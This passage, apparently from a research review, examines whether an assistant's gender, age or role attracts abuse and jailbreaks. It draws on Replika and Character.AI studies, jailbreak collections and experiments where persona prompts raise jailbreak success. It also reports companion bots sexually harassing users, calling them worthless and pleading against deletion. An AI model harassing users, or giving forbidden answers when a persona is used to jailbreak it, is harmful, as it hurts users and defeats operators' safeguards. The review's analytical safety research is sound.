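Some products also allow sexual role-play by design. When Depounti and colleagues collected their data in 2021, Replika's paid version included erotic role-play and sexting, so sexual talk was ordinary use. Character.AI filters out sexual acts, and Kieserman and colleagues, who studied its characters and its users' Reddit posts, found users sharing ways to get around the filter. Using these methods is jailbreaking, even if the user only wants to continue a romantic story. The same message can therefore be ordinary use on one app and an attack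 on another, which makes attempt rates hard to compare between products.

Comparing how the same person treats their female and male characters would control for differences between users, but not for differences in the characters' purposes, since one person might write a villain to fight with and a girlfriend to confide in.

An operator could get closer to a causal test by randomly varying which gender the character menu offers first. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 70% of users pick a female character when "female" comes first and 50% do when "male" comes first, and that 2.2% of the first group and 2.0% of the second abuse their bot. If the order affects abuse only through the gender people pick, then

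effect of a female character = (2.2% − 2.0%) ÷ (70% − 50%) = 1 percentage point

Detecting that difference reliably would take about 80,000 users in each group. The result would also apply only to people whose choice depended on the menu order, and they probably care least about the character's gender. Someone who came for a girlfriend will pick one regardless of the order, so the test can't measure how that person would treat a boyfriend.

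### What people build on Character.AI

Kieserman and colleagues drew two samples from their 5.76 million Character.AI characters. The popular set combines the 1,000 English-language characters with the most messages and the 1,000 with the most upvotes, for a total of 1,468 after removing duplicates. The general set is a random sample of 1,000 English-language characters. The researchers coded relationships and violence themselves. They used a language model to extract gender and age, and checked its output on 149 characters.

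| | Popular set | General set |
|---|---|---|
| Median number of messages exchanged | 28.8 million | 796 |
| At least one male character, where gender was clear | 87% | 79% |
| At least one female character, where gender was clear | 17% | 24% |
| At least one character aged 13 to 17, where an age was stated | 21% | 28% |
| Intimate relationship with the user | 63% | 51% |
| Unequal power | 26% | 16% |
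| Obsessive or controlling attachment | 18% | 9% |
| Violence or abuse | 22% | 12% |

The 21% and 28% figures cover only the descriptions that stated an age, 344 in the popular set and 157 in the general set, so they amount to about 5% and 4% of all the characters sampled. The true shares are probably higher, because a fifth of the popular characters had a school setting and many of those without a stated age may be teenagers. But the paper's discussion section greatly overstates the finding when it describes an "overwhelming majority" of characters as explicitly underage.

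Character.AI accepted users from the age of 13 at the time, and teenagers may well want to talk to characters their own age. The published tables don't show how many of the teenage characters were romantic partners, or who talked to them, so the tables are weak evidence about whether a youthful persona attracts adults who want to mistreat it.

Many popular characters are powerful men, such as a mafia boss or a chief executive, and the user plays an assistant or a captive. This is almost the reverse of a persona in which a young woman takes orders from the user. When a description includes violence, the character usually threatens or hurts the user. These users seem to have wanted the weaker role, at least in the opening scene.

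However, Kieserman and colleagues studied what creators wrote, not the conversations that followed. A user could choose the mafia boss and then insult him. The study shows high demand for dominant male characters, but not whether users abuse them less than female ones.

The sample also dates from April to August 2025, before Character.AI announced its ban on users under 18. The company has since filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy protection, on 12 October 2026, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). This US procedure lets a firm keep operating while it reorganises or sells itself. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), dated 2 December, names Smirks and Pangs Acquisition as the winning bidder for the platform, at over $32 million.

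The buyer plans to keep the service running, and existing users are to keep their characters and chat histories. The sale still needed court approval, with a hearing scheduled for 7 and 8 December, and the company expected to complete the sale around the end of the month. Accounts of under-18s and their data will not transfer. That data may include characters that teenagers had published, so a repeat of the study could find a different mix of ages.

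### "Girlfriend" bots on Replika

The best-known reports of people abusing companion bots come from Replika's forum on Reddit. *Men Are Creating AI Girlfriends and Then Verbally Abusing Them* (Bardhan, 2022), an article for the news site Futurism, described users who insulted their AI partners and posted the results. One said he had berated his bot whenever it tried to speak up. Another described a routine of insulting the bot one day and apologising the next. A third threatened to uninstall the app and reported that "she begged me not to."

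A day later, Taylor (2022) retold the story for Fortune in *Men are creating AI girlfriends, verbally abusing them, and bragging about it* and credited Futurism, so the two articles are not independent evidence.

These accounts show that some people abuse their companion characters, and the users' own descriptions make it hard to dismiss every case as a misread joke. Like the posted screenshots of Luda, the accounts can't show how common the abuse is, because some users post abusive conversations to boast and moderators delete the worst ones. Bardhan notes that most of the conversations people posted were affectionate.

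The share of forum posts that show abuse can differ greatly from the share of users who abuse their bots. Suppose 1% of users are abusive and are ten times as likely as other users to post about their chats. About 9% of posts would then show abuse. If moderators deleted nine out of ten of those, the share would fall back to about 1%. Researchers can't estimate how common abuse is in the app from forum posts without knowing how often each group posts and how much moderators delete.

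The bot's pleading may have encouraged the user who threatened to uninstall it by making the threat seem effective. Olivia Gambelin, an AI ethicist, told Bardhan that passive replies encourage users to continue. The forum posts can't show whether this is true either, because users who enjoyed the pleading were more likely to post it.

Depounti and colleagues studied a Replika forum more systematically. It had about 30,000 members, most of whom discussed the bot as a girlfriend. Between January and May 2021, the researchers collected the top-voted posts from each of nine weeks and one randomly chosen month. This gave them 110 posts, averaging 25 comments each, which they read for recurring themes.

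Users wanted a girlfriend who followed their "training" but still seemed to have a mind of her own. They admired bots that were sexy, caring and interested in video games. They complained about repetitive answers, and some said their bots were manipulating them with sex. The researchers interpret this as a fantasy of male control over both women and technology.

That reading is plausible, but control in this sense is broader than abuse. Choosing a partner's hobbies would be controlling in a marriage, whereas Replika let users pick their bot's hobbies from a menu and told them to train their bots. Threatening to delete the bot unless it obeys is much closer to abuse.

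The study also has rare evidence on youthfulness. The avatars usually looked young, and some users liked their bots to be needy and childlike, comparing them to pets or describing them as a parent might describe a child. Depounti and colleagues argue that these users eroticised the bots' powerlessness. But users also felt guilty when they neglected their bots, and wanted to protect them. Childlike cues seem to have prompted care as well as a wish for control, which complicates the claim that a youthful persona invites mistreatment.

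All the bots users discussed there were female, so the study doesn't show whether people treat AI boyfriends the same way. Collecting the posts with the most votes also favours themes that many members enjoyed, so a lonely confession or an unpopular boast could easily be missed.

Companion bots also harass users. *AI-induced Sexual Harassment* (Namvarpour, Pauwels and Razi, 2025) identified 800 complaints of sexual harassment by Replika among 35,105 negative app reviews, and *The Dark Side of AI Companionship* (2024) records Replika telling users that they were worthless. A hostile or sexual exchange in a transcript therefore doesn't show that the user started it.

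### *Beyond Her*

A character's role could matter more than its gender or age, since a villain and a mentor give users different things to respond to. *Beyond Her* (Deng, Xie and colleagues, 2026) looked at roles in two studies of adults in Australia who already used role-play companions.

They first interviewed 16 users, who often chose characters to match their mood. One woman vented to a harsh character, but its replies made her angrier. She said the quarrel left her more likely to be blunt with people who crossed a line. A man who repeatedly started sexual conversations with a female companion said he had to be "very careful" not to go further, because the system would give him anything. Others complained of unwanted sexual behavior from characters.

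For the second study, Deng and colleagues built their own platform with versions of 500 popular Character.AI characters, all running on GPT-4.1. The 102 participants used it for seven days and then stayed off it for seven. Their conversations produced 17,305 pairs of user messages and character replies.

The researchers sorted the characters into mentors, supportive friends, antagonists and romantic companions, and compared how users' moods changed during a session. Mentors and friends improved the mood of every group of users. With romantic companions, mood declined slightly on average among the most distressed users and improved among mainly anxious ones. They did not compare risky talk between roles, so the study can't show whether people abuse an antagonist or a romantic companion more than a mentor.

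The researchers compared risky talk across users grouped by depression, loneliness and social anxiety. They screened the conversations with OpenAI's moderation tool, and two of them checked what it flagged.

| Group | Users | Message pairs | Flagged pairs | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 57 | 9,211 | 2,226 | 24.2% |
| Mainly anxious | 12 | 2,421 | 146 | 6.0% |
| Mildly distressed | 10 | 1,661 | 186 | 11.2% |
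| Depressed, lonely and anxious | 23 | 4,012 | 354 | 8.8% |

Healthy users had about 39 flagged message-and-reply pairs each, compared with 12 to 19 in the other groups. This counts against the idea that distressed people are responsible for most of the risky talk. But these are group figures, and a few people who enjoyed fight scenes could account for much of the difference. Flagged talk was also less regular from day to day in the other three groups. The researchers suggest that healthy users were deliberately testing boundaries, while vulnerable users ran into content they didn't want. That may be right, but the counts don't show who introduced the content, because the tool flagged each message together with its reply.

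They don't measure abuse of the character either. In two of the examples, the participant wasn't attacking the character. In one, an example of "harassment", a participant agrees with Spider-Man's Miles Morales that "fat cats" is a good name for the rich. In the other, an example of violence, a participant describes cutting up an enemy, and the villain Sukuna cheers the participant on.

Only 23 of the 17,305 pairs (about 0.1%) had a sexual flag, a rate far too low to represent companion apps that sell erotic role-play. The participants had agreed to let researchers collect their chats, and the characters generally refused explicit requests. Harassment flags fell from about 8.0% of pairs on the first day to 3.8% on the seventh, which is consistent with the novelty wearing off.

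Deng and colleagues do not report the characters' gender or age, so their results neither support nor undermine the claim about personas. Someone with access to the logs could add both details, because the characters come from a known list. But participants chose which characters to talk to, so a difference between female and male characters could again be a selection effect.

### Cruelty in a story and cruelty to a partner

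A word list would flag both of these conversations. In one, a user writing a fantasy story with a companion bot plays a warlord who tells a captured servant that she is worthless and threatens to kill her. In the other, a user comes home after a bad day, tells the girlfriend bot he has talked to every evening for a year that she is worthless, and threatens to delete her.

Only the second user is clearly abusing the assistant. In the first conversation, the warlord is speaking to the servant, while the user is writing the story with the bot. The user may step out of the story to praise the scene, or ask for the servant to escape in the next chapter. A threat to delete the app is one the user can carry out, and it makes little sense inside a story about a warlord.

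The distinction matters even if neither bot can suffer, because the definition of abuse concerns what the user does. An insult can therefore be abusive even if its target is not sentient, which is how Yochanan Bigman, a researcher at Yale, described chatbots to Bardhan. A separate question is whether insulting a bot makes people crueller to each other or lets them work off their anger. Bardhan raises both possibilities but gives no evidence for either.

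The distinction is less clear for a user who writes only scenes in which a girlfriend is humiliated, or for the user who insulted a Replika bot and apologised the next day. The apology suggests that the user treated the bot as a partner, but it could also have been part of a script about a bad relationship. People who label such conversations need an "unclear" category, and they need to see the character's description and the whole exchange. Sexual role-play with a child character may be illegal even if it is fiction, and a story can be a cover for a jailbreak.

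How researchers handle these cases could change which gender appears to receive more abuse. Suppose users insult a mafia boss bot in 200 of 1,000 conversations and a girlfriend bot in 50 of 1,000. The insults are part of the story in 190 of the mafia boss conversations and 20 of the girlfriend conversations. Researchers using a word list would count four times as many abusive conversations with the male character. If they instead read the conversations and excluded insults that were part of the story, they would count 10 with the mafia boss and 30 with the girlfriend.

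## Jailbreak attempts and their success across personas

There is very little evidence on whether people who try to jailbreak assistants target some personas more than others. There is more evidence on whether a persona changes what a model will answer, but hardly any of it isolates the effect of gender or age.

### How attackers choose their targets

Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do Anything Now*, collected 15,140 prompts shared on Reddit, Discord and several websites between December 2022 and December 2023, of which 1,405 were jailbreaks. One of the websites, FlowGPT, required people to name the model each prompt was for. About 90% of the jailbreaks there were for GPT-3.5, which then ran the free version of ChatGPT, and less than 3% were for GPT-4.

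The obvious explanation for the 90% is that ChatGPT was famous and anyone could use it, so the figure may not reflect a preference for targeting it. Suppose a site has 1,000 ordinary prompts, 900 of them for one model, and 100 jailbreaks, 90 of them for the same model. Jailbreaks then make up one in eleven prompts both for that model and for the other models combined.

Shen and colleagues' search also favoured ChatGPT, because they picked subreddits and Discord servers by looking for the word "ChatGPT" and would have missed a forum devoted to breaking a companion bot. Some of the jailbreaks contain characters the attackers made up, which anyone searching the collection for women's names could easily mistake for the personas under attack.

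The stated target is even less informative because many jailbreaks work on more than one model, so someone can paste the same text into several chatbots without choosing between their personas. The most effective jailbreaks in the collection were written for ChatGPT, but they also obtained forbidden answers at least 91% of the time from Google's PaLM 2 and from two open models, ChatGLM and Vicuna.

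Of the 803 accounts that shared jailbreaks, 632 shared only one. The most prolific account refined and shared 36 over 250 days, and soon moved from GPT-3.5 to newer models such as GPT-4 and Google's Bard. Its owner seems to have been interested in new releases rather than in a type of character.

Later collections have the same gap. *PrompTrend* (2025) sorts jailbreaks by where they first appeared and by the maker of the model. Those from Discord succeeded 3.9% of the time against Anthropic's Claude models and 1.6% of the time against OpenAI's. Claude, unlike ChatGPT, has a personal name, but the two companies also train and protect their models differently, so the name may not explain the difference. Success rates also don't show which assistant attackers preferred.

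*JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) combined 3,900 jailbreaks from 2023 with 19,650 harmless queries to test software that detects attacks. Jailbreaks make up 17% of the total, but this is not an attempt rate because the two groups were collected differently. The harmless queries came from a log of real chats, while many of the jailbreaks came from archived copies of a website where users voted on them. Those jailbreaks were sampled in proportion to their votes, so a popular one appears many times regardless of how often people used it. The dataset also draws on Shen and colleagues' collection, so the two are not independent.

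Companies' own traffic would be a much better source, but Piet and colleagues note that privacy restrictions make it unavailable. Even a company would have to be careful when comparing personas launched at different times. In Piet and colleagues' data, a detector trained on the first month's jailbreaks missed 0.2% of attacks initially and 5.5% nine months later. If a company used such a detector without retraining it, a persona launched nine months after another would seem to receive about 5% fewer attacks even if the true numbers were equal.

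Public chat logs do contain real attempts, but nobody varied a persona in the Chatbot Arena data that Zeng and colleagues analysed.

In jailbreak contests, the organisers largely choose the target. In HackAPrompt, a global competition that Inie and colleagues describe, entrants nearly always had to make a model print the same fixed phrase. The ten levels differed in their filters, the complexity of the surrounding instructions and the exact output required. Even if the organisers had offered a choice of characters, entrants would presumably have picked whichever seemed easiest to beat, so their choices would not have shown a preference for targeting women or young people.

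Professional testing is no more informative about how personas affect jailbreak success. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* compares four widely used sets of test prompts by their size, origin, labelling and definition of harm. The comparison does not cover the target's persona, and the prompts have no fixed target until an evaluator runs them on a model. After interviewing 22 people who work with such data, the researchers concluded that practitioners tend to overlook the context in which people use a model.

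Interviews with attackers are better evidence about motives. Inie and colleagues report that whenever a major company released a new language model, public accounts of its failures appeared within hours. A few prolific contributors became so well known for their jailbreaks that model developers relied on them. People who want that kind of attention have good reason to attack a famous new product, whatever its persona. However, the researchers recruited the most active participants in public discussions, so their sample probably overrepresents people who enjoy an audience and underrepresents people who want dangerous instructions, who have reason to keep quiet.

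Fame and novelty also explain the attacks on Tay and Luda at least as well as gender and age do.

None of these sources isolates gender or age, so whether attackers seek out feminine or youthful assistants is untested. They might, since differences in popularity are large enough to hide a moderate effect of persona. If a young female persona raised the attempt rate per user by half, but a plain assistant had 100 times as many users, the plain assistant would still receive about 67 times as many attempts. For now, operators have no good evidence that making a character older or male would reduce jailbreak attempts.

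### Unsafe answers on 16 character platforms

The broadest evidence on how characters answer comes from Wei, Zhang and Tyson's *Benchmarking and Understanding Safety Risks in AI Character Platforms* (2025), presented at the NDSS security conference in February 2026. They tested 16 popular websites, including Character.AI and JanitorAI, where users create and share characters. On each site they chose the 100 most popular characters they could identify and 100 others at random.

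The test used 5,000 questions from a publicly available safety benchmark, covering 16 categories such as fraud, privacy and illegal activities. The researchers split the questions at random into 100 lists of 50 and gave each character one list, starting a new chat for every question. A language model judged whether each answer was safe, and it agreed with human judgements on 85% of a sample of 500 answers.

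The characters gave unsafe answers to 65.1% of the questions on average, compared with 17.7% for ten general-purpose models. Rates ranged across the platforms from just under 39% at LoveScape to about 80% at Joyland, while all the general-purpose models were below 25%.

Wei and colleagues used the benchmark's harder, "attack-enhanced" questions but added no jailbreaks of their own, because they wanted to approximate ordinary use, so these figures are not quite jailbreak success rates. Many platforms also modify their models to stay in character and to allow sexual content, and their filters differ from those of the general models, so the gap of 47 percentage points does not isolate the effect of a persona. A plain assistant on one of these platforms might also have given many unsafe answers.

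To compare characters across platforms, the researchers subtracted each platform's average:

normalised score = character's share of unsafe answers − platform's share of unsafe answers

Each character's score is its rate of unsafe answers minus the average rate on its platform, so a positive score means that the character is less safe than average. A character that answers 70% of its questions unsafely scores −0.10 on Joyland, where the average is about 80%, and +0.31 on LoveScape, where the average is about 39%. Subtracting the average prevents a very unsafe platform with many female characters, for example, from making female characters in general look unsafe.

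| Type of character | Average normalised score |
|---|---|
| Female | 0.019 |
| Male | 0.021 |
| Non-binary | −0.008 |
| Gender not applicable | −0.037 |
| Child | −0.097 |
| Other age groups | About 0.003 |
| Physically weak | −0.083 |
| Physically strong | 0.024 |
| Victim of some harm or loss | −0.03 |
| Not a victim | 0.015 |
| Sex worker, villain, criminal or adult content creator | Above 0.15 |

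The 0.019 is evidently the figure for female characters, although the sentence that gives it mistakenly has "non-binary".

Female, male and non-binary characters did not differ significantly, and the gap between female and male characters was only 0.2 percentage points. The researchers balanced each set of 100 characters to include about 50 of each gender, which gives roughly 1,500 female and 1,500 male characters. If the characters' scores had a standard deviation of 0.2, a sample of that size would usually detect a gap of about two percentage points. The result is therefore reasonable evidence against a large average difference between female and male characters on these platforms.

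Characters to which gender does not apply were almost six percentage points safer than male or female ones, and this difference accounts for the overall statistical association between gender and safety. These characters may well include narrators, machines and tools, which are less likely to be the user's lover or enemy, two relationships with some of the highest unsafety scores. Removing the gender from a girlfriend character while keeping the romance might therefore change its safety very little.

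The result for child characters is also hard to interpret, because the platforms confine them to modes that are not supposed to produce adult content. On all nine platforms that had characters in both adult and non-adult modes, the adult-mode characters were less safe, significantly so on five.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that characters of every age give unsafe answers to 50% of questions in non-adult mode and 65% in adult mode. If all child characters use non-adult mode and adult characters are split evenly between the two, children will average 50% and adults 57.5%, although age makes no difference within either mode. Comparing child characters with adult characters in non-adult mode would be fairer.

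The child characters could be unsafe even with lower scores. A character ten points below a platform average of 65% still answers 55% of questions unsafely. Characters that were not supposed to produce adult content failed an average of 46% of the adult-content questions.

Wei and colleagues found that teenagers scored much like adults, so their data show no sign that a teenage or young adult persona generally weakens a model's safeguards.

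Occupation was significantly associated with unsafe answers in 14 of the 16 categories, more than any other demographic feature. Gender was associated with them in ten and age in three. The ten least safe occupations included school students and maids, which fits the idea that youthful or servile characters are easier to exploit, but they also included business leaders, villains and spies. Users may also write many of the students and maids for sexual stories, in which case the difference could come from adult mode.

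Physically weak characters and victims gave fewer unsafe answers than average, while cruel, vain and corrupt ones scored about 0.13. This is evidence against the idea that vulnerable characters are easier to jailbreak. A model playing a villain has instructions to behave badly, and the researchers worry that this extends to giving practical advice about real crimes.

Popular characters were less safe than randomly chosen ones on 13 of the 16 platforms, and the difference was significant on eight. Users may prefer characters that refuse less, or the traits that make a character entertaining may also make it less safe. If users do seek out characters that refuse less, a persona that weakens safeguards will also attract people who want forbidden answers. This selection effect could raise the attempt rate even if users have no preference for a persona's gender or age.

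These are all correlations. The characters had different authors and their descriptions differed in many ways, whereas a controlled experiment would change only the persona.

### The same attacks under different system prompts

In *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (August 2026), Park, Kim and colleagues took 50 harmful requests and used three existing attack methods to turn each into a jailbreak aimed at a model with no persona. They then sent the same jailbreaks to the same model under five system prompts, each describing a personality built around one of the "Big Five" traits from psychology: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism.

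The researchers repeated this with seven open models released in 2023 and 2024, all small and old by current standards. They set the models to always choose the most likely next word, so that random variation in the replies would not look like an effect of the persona. These were the success rates for one of the attack methods.

| Model | No persona | Openness | Conscientiousness | Extraversion | Agreeableness | Neuroticism |
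|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 2% | 14% | 58% | 16% | 10% | 44% |
| Llama 2 13B | 14% | 38% | 14% | 18% | 6% | 22% |
| Llama 3 8B | 88% | 84% | 76% | 80% | 72% | 72% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 90% | 82% | 86% | 38% | 52% | 72% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 92% | 96% | 90% | 94% | 96% | 92% |
| Mistral 7B | 98% | 100% | 92% | 96% | 98% | 98% |
| Vicuna 7B | 96% | 98% | 94% | 96% | 96% | 96% |

The largest increase was on Llama 2 7B, where the conscientious personality raised the success rate from 2% to 58%. The same personality raised the rate there by only four percentage points with another attack method and had no effect with the third. The most protective personality cut the success rate on Llama 3.1 from 54% to 2% with an attack method not shown in the table.

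No trait consistently raised or lowered the jailbreak success rate across models. In the table, the personality prompts raised the rate in 13 cases, lowered it in 15 and left it unchanged in seven. All five prompts raised it on Llama 2 7B and lowered it on both Llama 3 models. On five of the seven models, jailbreaks succeeded at least 88% of the time without a persona, so a personality prompt could not have raised the rate much.

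Park and colleagues emphasise that in 18 of the 21 combinations of model and attack, at least one of the five personality prompts raised the success rate above that of the plain model. This is little evidence that personas generally weaken safeguards, because chance alone would produce about the same count. If the six success rates fell in random order, the plain model's would be the highest only one time in six, so at least one personality would exceed it in about 17 or 18 of the 21 combinations. The size of the shifts is better evidence that personas matter, since a jump from one success to 29 on the same 50 requests is very unlikely to be noise.

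Small shifts are less convincing because the samples are small. A success rate of 14% means seven successes out of 50 requests, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 26%.

The researchers also had a language model write ten paraphrases of each personality prompt, and tested them on Llama 2 13B with the attack in the table. The traits stayed in the same order, from openness, with the highest average success rate (46.8%), to agreeableness, with the lowest (18.4%). The meaning of a prompt therefore affected the success rate, not just its exact wording.

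But the wording also mattered. The original agreeableness prompt reduced the success rate from 14% to 6%, while its paraphrases raised it above 14% on average. An evaluator's conclusion about whether an agreeable persona protects this model would therefore have depended on which wording they tested. Comparing one female description with one male description could mislead in the same way.

Everyday roles also had large effects. Park and colleagues tested a model with 15 role prompts that users had shared online. Without a role, jailbreaks succeeded 14% of the time. A philosophy tutor role raised the rate to 64%, while the role of a performance engineer who improves code lowered it to 4%. The researchers could not readily explain the differences from the content of the prompts.

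If that 16-fold range held in a real product, it would far outweigh a doubling of the attempt rate. The exact ratio would differ for another model or attack, so an operator has to measure it on its own system.

Park and colleagues looked for an explanation in the hidden states of Llama 2 13B, the long lists of numbers into which the model converts a conversation before it writes a reply. They trained a simple classifier to predict from these numbers whether a jailbreak would succeed. In effect, the classifier placed each conversation on a line from likely refusal to likely compliance.

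The personality prompts shifted the average conversation along this line, and those that shifted it further towards compliance had higher success rates. The correlation was 0.94, but it rests on only six points (the plain model and the five personalities). It fell to 0.61 when the researchers applied the same classifier to the everyday roles. They do not claim that position on the line causes the model to comply, but the result suggests how an apparently irrelevant description could weaken a safeguard, by altering the model's internal state before it generates a reply.

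Without a jailbreak, none of the harmful requests succeeded under any of the personality prompts. This suggests that a character description alone does not explain the high rates on the character platforms, and that the platforms' modified models and weak filters probably contribute. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different questions, models and judges.

Park and colleagues did not test gender or age, and there seems to be no published experiment that tries the same jailbreaks on personas differing only in those features. Agreeableness is perhaps the closest trait to the stereotype of the warm, obliging female assistant. It produced the lowest jailbreak success rate of the five personalities on both Llama 2 models, which gives little reason to think that warmth makes a model easy to jailbreak. But an agreeable personality is not a gender, and on Llama 2 7B jailbreaks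 still succeeded more often with the agreeable persona than with no persona.

The large shifts in this experiment are compatible with the tiny gender gap on the character platforms, because Wei and colleagues averaged over thousands of characters, whereas Park and colleagues looked at individual prompts. If changing a character from male to female raised the success rate by 20 points for half of all characters and lowered it by 20 points for the rest, the average difference would be zero. An operator launching one character needs results for that character, which the average can't provide.

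### The assistant's persona and the user's

Cues about the user can also change a model's answers, even when the assistant's persona stays the same. For example, a person might sound like a child or mention being a grandmother, or the operator might add to the system prompt that the users are schoolchildren.

Han, Jeon and colleagues tested the effect of a user's voice as part of *Safety for Whom?* (October 2026), a study of assistants for devices such as smart glasses. They selected 290 harmful requests, each with a short video from the wearer's point of view. They generated every request in five synthetic voices and played each version to one model, Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, keeping the words, video and instructions the same.

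| User's apparent age and sex | Unsafe responses |
|---|---|
| Girl | 70.3% |
| Woman, voice A | 68.3% |
| Woman, voice B | 72.1% |
| Boy | 69.3% |
| Man | 72.1% |

The differences were small. Unsafe responses were 0.2 percentage points more common for the girl than for the two women on average (95% confidence interval −2.4 to +2.8), and 2.8 points less common for the boy than for the man (95% confidence interval −6.6 to +1.0). They were 0.5 points more common for the male voices than for the female voices, and that interval also included zero. The two women differed by 3.8 points, the largest gap between any two voices.

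The last result shows the risk of using a single voice to represent a sex or an age. If Han and colleagues had used only voice A for women, they would have found a gap of 3.8 points between the woman and the man, but with only voice B they would have found none. They had only two male voices, a boy and a man, so they could not separate the effect of sex from the peculiarities of those voices. The experiment makes a large effect of voice unlikely for the one fairly small model it tested, but provides little evidence about others.

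Equal treatment of users may also not be desirable. A request to share one's location publicly, for example, may be riskier when it comes from a child. Han and colleagues consider it a weakness that the model was no more cautious with children. For requests that could harm the speaker, both child voices received unsafe responses 80.6% of the time, and the adult voices received them 79.2% to 80.6% of the time.

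Written information about a user's age can have a much stronger effect. *MinorBench* (2025), a set of questions unsuitable for children, compares system prompts with different amounts of guidance. Safety scores rose sharply only when the prompt stated that the user was 12 years old. A stated age may be easier for models to use than the sound of a voice. But the two studies used different models and questions, so the contrast doesn't prove that text works better.

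The finding does not suggest that a 12-year-old persona would make an assistant safer. "The user is 12" gives the model a reason to withhold unsuitable material, whereas "You are 12" tells it to play a child, perhaps for an adult, and it might respond by refusing more or by imitating a child's poor judgement. Wei and colleagues had to separate character from user when they used a language model to label their characters, because descriptions on character platforms often cover both. Their instructions told the model to analyse only the character.

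The assistant's persona and the user's also differ in who controls them. An operator can choose the assistant's age and gender, but users can lie about their own, so an attacker who learns that a model is more permissive with adults will claim to be one. An experiment on the assistant's age has to keep the information about the user fixed. If it compares a cheerful 12-year-old persona that chats with classmates to a teacher persona that chats with colleagues, any difference in safety could come entirely from the change of audience.

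## Abuse as a reason to change a character's design

The case for redesigning a persona because users abuse it has four premises: some personas attract more sexual abuse than others, the abuse harms someone, a different design would reduce it, and the benefits of the change would outweigh its drawbacks. The first premise has reasonable support for female personas, mostly from the logs of older chatbots, but almost none for youthful ones.

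The second premise is harder to establish because, if the software feels nothing, any victim of the abuse has to be someone else. UTS reports that some people in the Korean online community called the harassment of Lee Luda a "crime without a victim".

### Spillover to other people

The people usually thought to be harmed by abuse of an assistant are the women the user deals with afterwards. *Ascribing consciousness to artificial intelligence* describes two opposite predictions. On the "relief" view, venting at a chatbot leaves the user with less anger to direct at people. On the "practice" view, the user gets used to insulting others and does it more. According to the paper, the practice view is better supported.

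Lima and Morisseau are more sceptical and see little evidence that people who abuse assistants carry that behaviour over to other people. They compare this worry to earlier fears about violent video games, which later research has largely reassessed. In 2018 Cercas Curry and Rieser used the same comparison to argue the opposite, citing research that linked violent games to a readiness for real violence, so the comparison doesn't settle much.

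*How Human is AI?* (2026) reports the experiment closest to the question. Participants interacted with ChatGPT, some blaming it for poor work and others encouraging it to feel proud. They then wrote an email to a subordinate who had skipped a required test before a product launch. Those who had blamed ChatGPT expressed more negative emotion in their emails, with an average score of 2.21 against 1.38 for the other group. Because the experiment compared blame with praise, the difference may owe as much to praise softening the emails as to blame making them harsher. The experiment also covered only the minutes after a single session, and criticising a chatbot's work is very different from sexually harassing it.

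Larger experiments have found that interacting with bots can affect how people treat other humans afterwards, even without any abuse. Harrell and Traeger (2025) had 4,171 people play cooperation games with partners described as bots or humans. Those who had played with a bot cooperated less with the next human. In *People judge others more harshly after talking to bots*, Tey, Mazar and colleagues (2024) report two studies with 1,261 participants, in which people who had worked on a creative task with an AI rated another person's work more negatively than people who thought they had worked with a human. If ordinary use has these effects, giving the assistant a man's voice would not obviously remove them.

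Abuse might be a reason to make a character less human. LSE's *How friendly AI makes us treat real people worse* describes research led by Hye-young Kim in which more humanlike AI made people more willing to mistreat real people, perhaps because they began to see humans as more like machines. That would be a reason against any lifelike persona, female or male.

Yang, Palma and Drichoutis varied gender in two online experiments, in which people decided whether to delegate a search to a female or male virtual assistant, or to a human with the same characteristics. Experience with the assistants mildly affected people's choices about humans. The effect mainly hurt men, because people who had dealt with a male assistant that performed poorly became less likely to choose male humans.

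No study seems to have measured whether sexually abusing a female assistant changes how someone treats women, so spillover to women is still a plausible conjecture. Researchers could hardly ask volunteers to harass an assistant for months, but they could randomly assign a female or male persona to existing users of an assistant, then track how those users talk to women. A company whose customers talk to a chatbot before a human agent would already have much of the data.

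### Other possible victims

A demeaning character could be harmful regardless of what its users do next. An assistant with a woman's voice that thanks people for insults makes that response seem normal, and even Lima and Morisseau, who are sceptical, accept that such replies reflect and reinforce ideas about women. But this harm comes from the reply and would largely disappear if the same female character rejected the insults, so it is a better argument for rewriting the script than for changing the voice.

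Abercrombie, Cercas Curry and colleagues note in *Alexa, Google, Siri* (2021) that people called Alexa report sexist abuse and harassment for sharing their name with Amazon's assistant. Amazon could have avoided this by using an invented name, which would have been easy to do before the launch.

Abuse may also harm bystanders. In *Robots Need the Ability to Navigate Abusive Interactions*, Garcia Goo, Winkle and colleagues showed each of 417 people, mostly young adults, one of four 11-second videos. In each video, a man shoved a victim against a table and then suffocated them. The victim was a woman, a man, or a small humanoid robot presented as female or male.

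Viewers were more distressed when the victim was female, by about half a standard deviation, roughly twice the difference between human and robot victims. Women and non-binary viewers were more distressed than men, and men found the abuse funnier when the victim was a robot. Garcia Goo and colleagues acknowledge that the effect of the victim's gender could instead reflect a tendency to play down violence against men.

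The finding matters for assistants in kitchens and classrooms, where other people can hear, although watching a simulated strangling is very different from overhearing someone swear at a speaker. Lima and Morisseau argue that listeners are likely to take sexist remarks to an assistant as remarks about real women. They see much less risk when the user is alone.

Staff who read chatbot logs are the most obvious human audience for the abuse, and the least studied. In the ConvAbuse project, at least three students read each insult in the sample, which they would not otherwise have seen. Nobody seems to have measured how reading chatbot logs affects reviewers, or whether abuse of a female persona is worse to read. Software that hides the worst messages would help these workers without changing the character.

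With children, the concern is that habits learned from talking to an agent will carry over to people. In *Can Conversational Agents Change the Way Children Talk to People?* (Hiniker, Wang and colleagues, 2021), an animated agent taught 22 children aged five to ten that saying "bungo" would make it talk faster. When a parent later spoke very slowly, 15 of the children said "bungo" to the parent unprompted. Only four said it to a researcher they had just met.

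The children quickly picked up a habit from a machine, but most of them judged where it was appropriate. They treated it as a game with their parents. "Bungo" is harmless, and a child may know that an insult is different. In the University of Washington's *Alexa, Siri make kids bossier?* (2021), Hiniker said that conversations with an agent might still subtly influence children's words or tone with other people.

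The last candidate is the AI itself. In August 2025 Anthropic gave its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models the ability to end a conversation in its chat apps after persistent abuse or repeated harmful requests. The company called this a precaution in case the models have welfare, and said it was highly uncertain whether they have moral status. If they do, the total amount of abuse matters more than the persona's gender, because the same model can play a woman, a man or a character with no gender. Swapping a female persona for a male one would then help the model only if users abused the new character less, or less severely.

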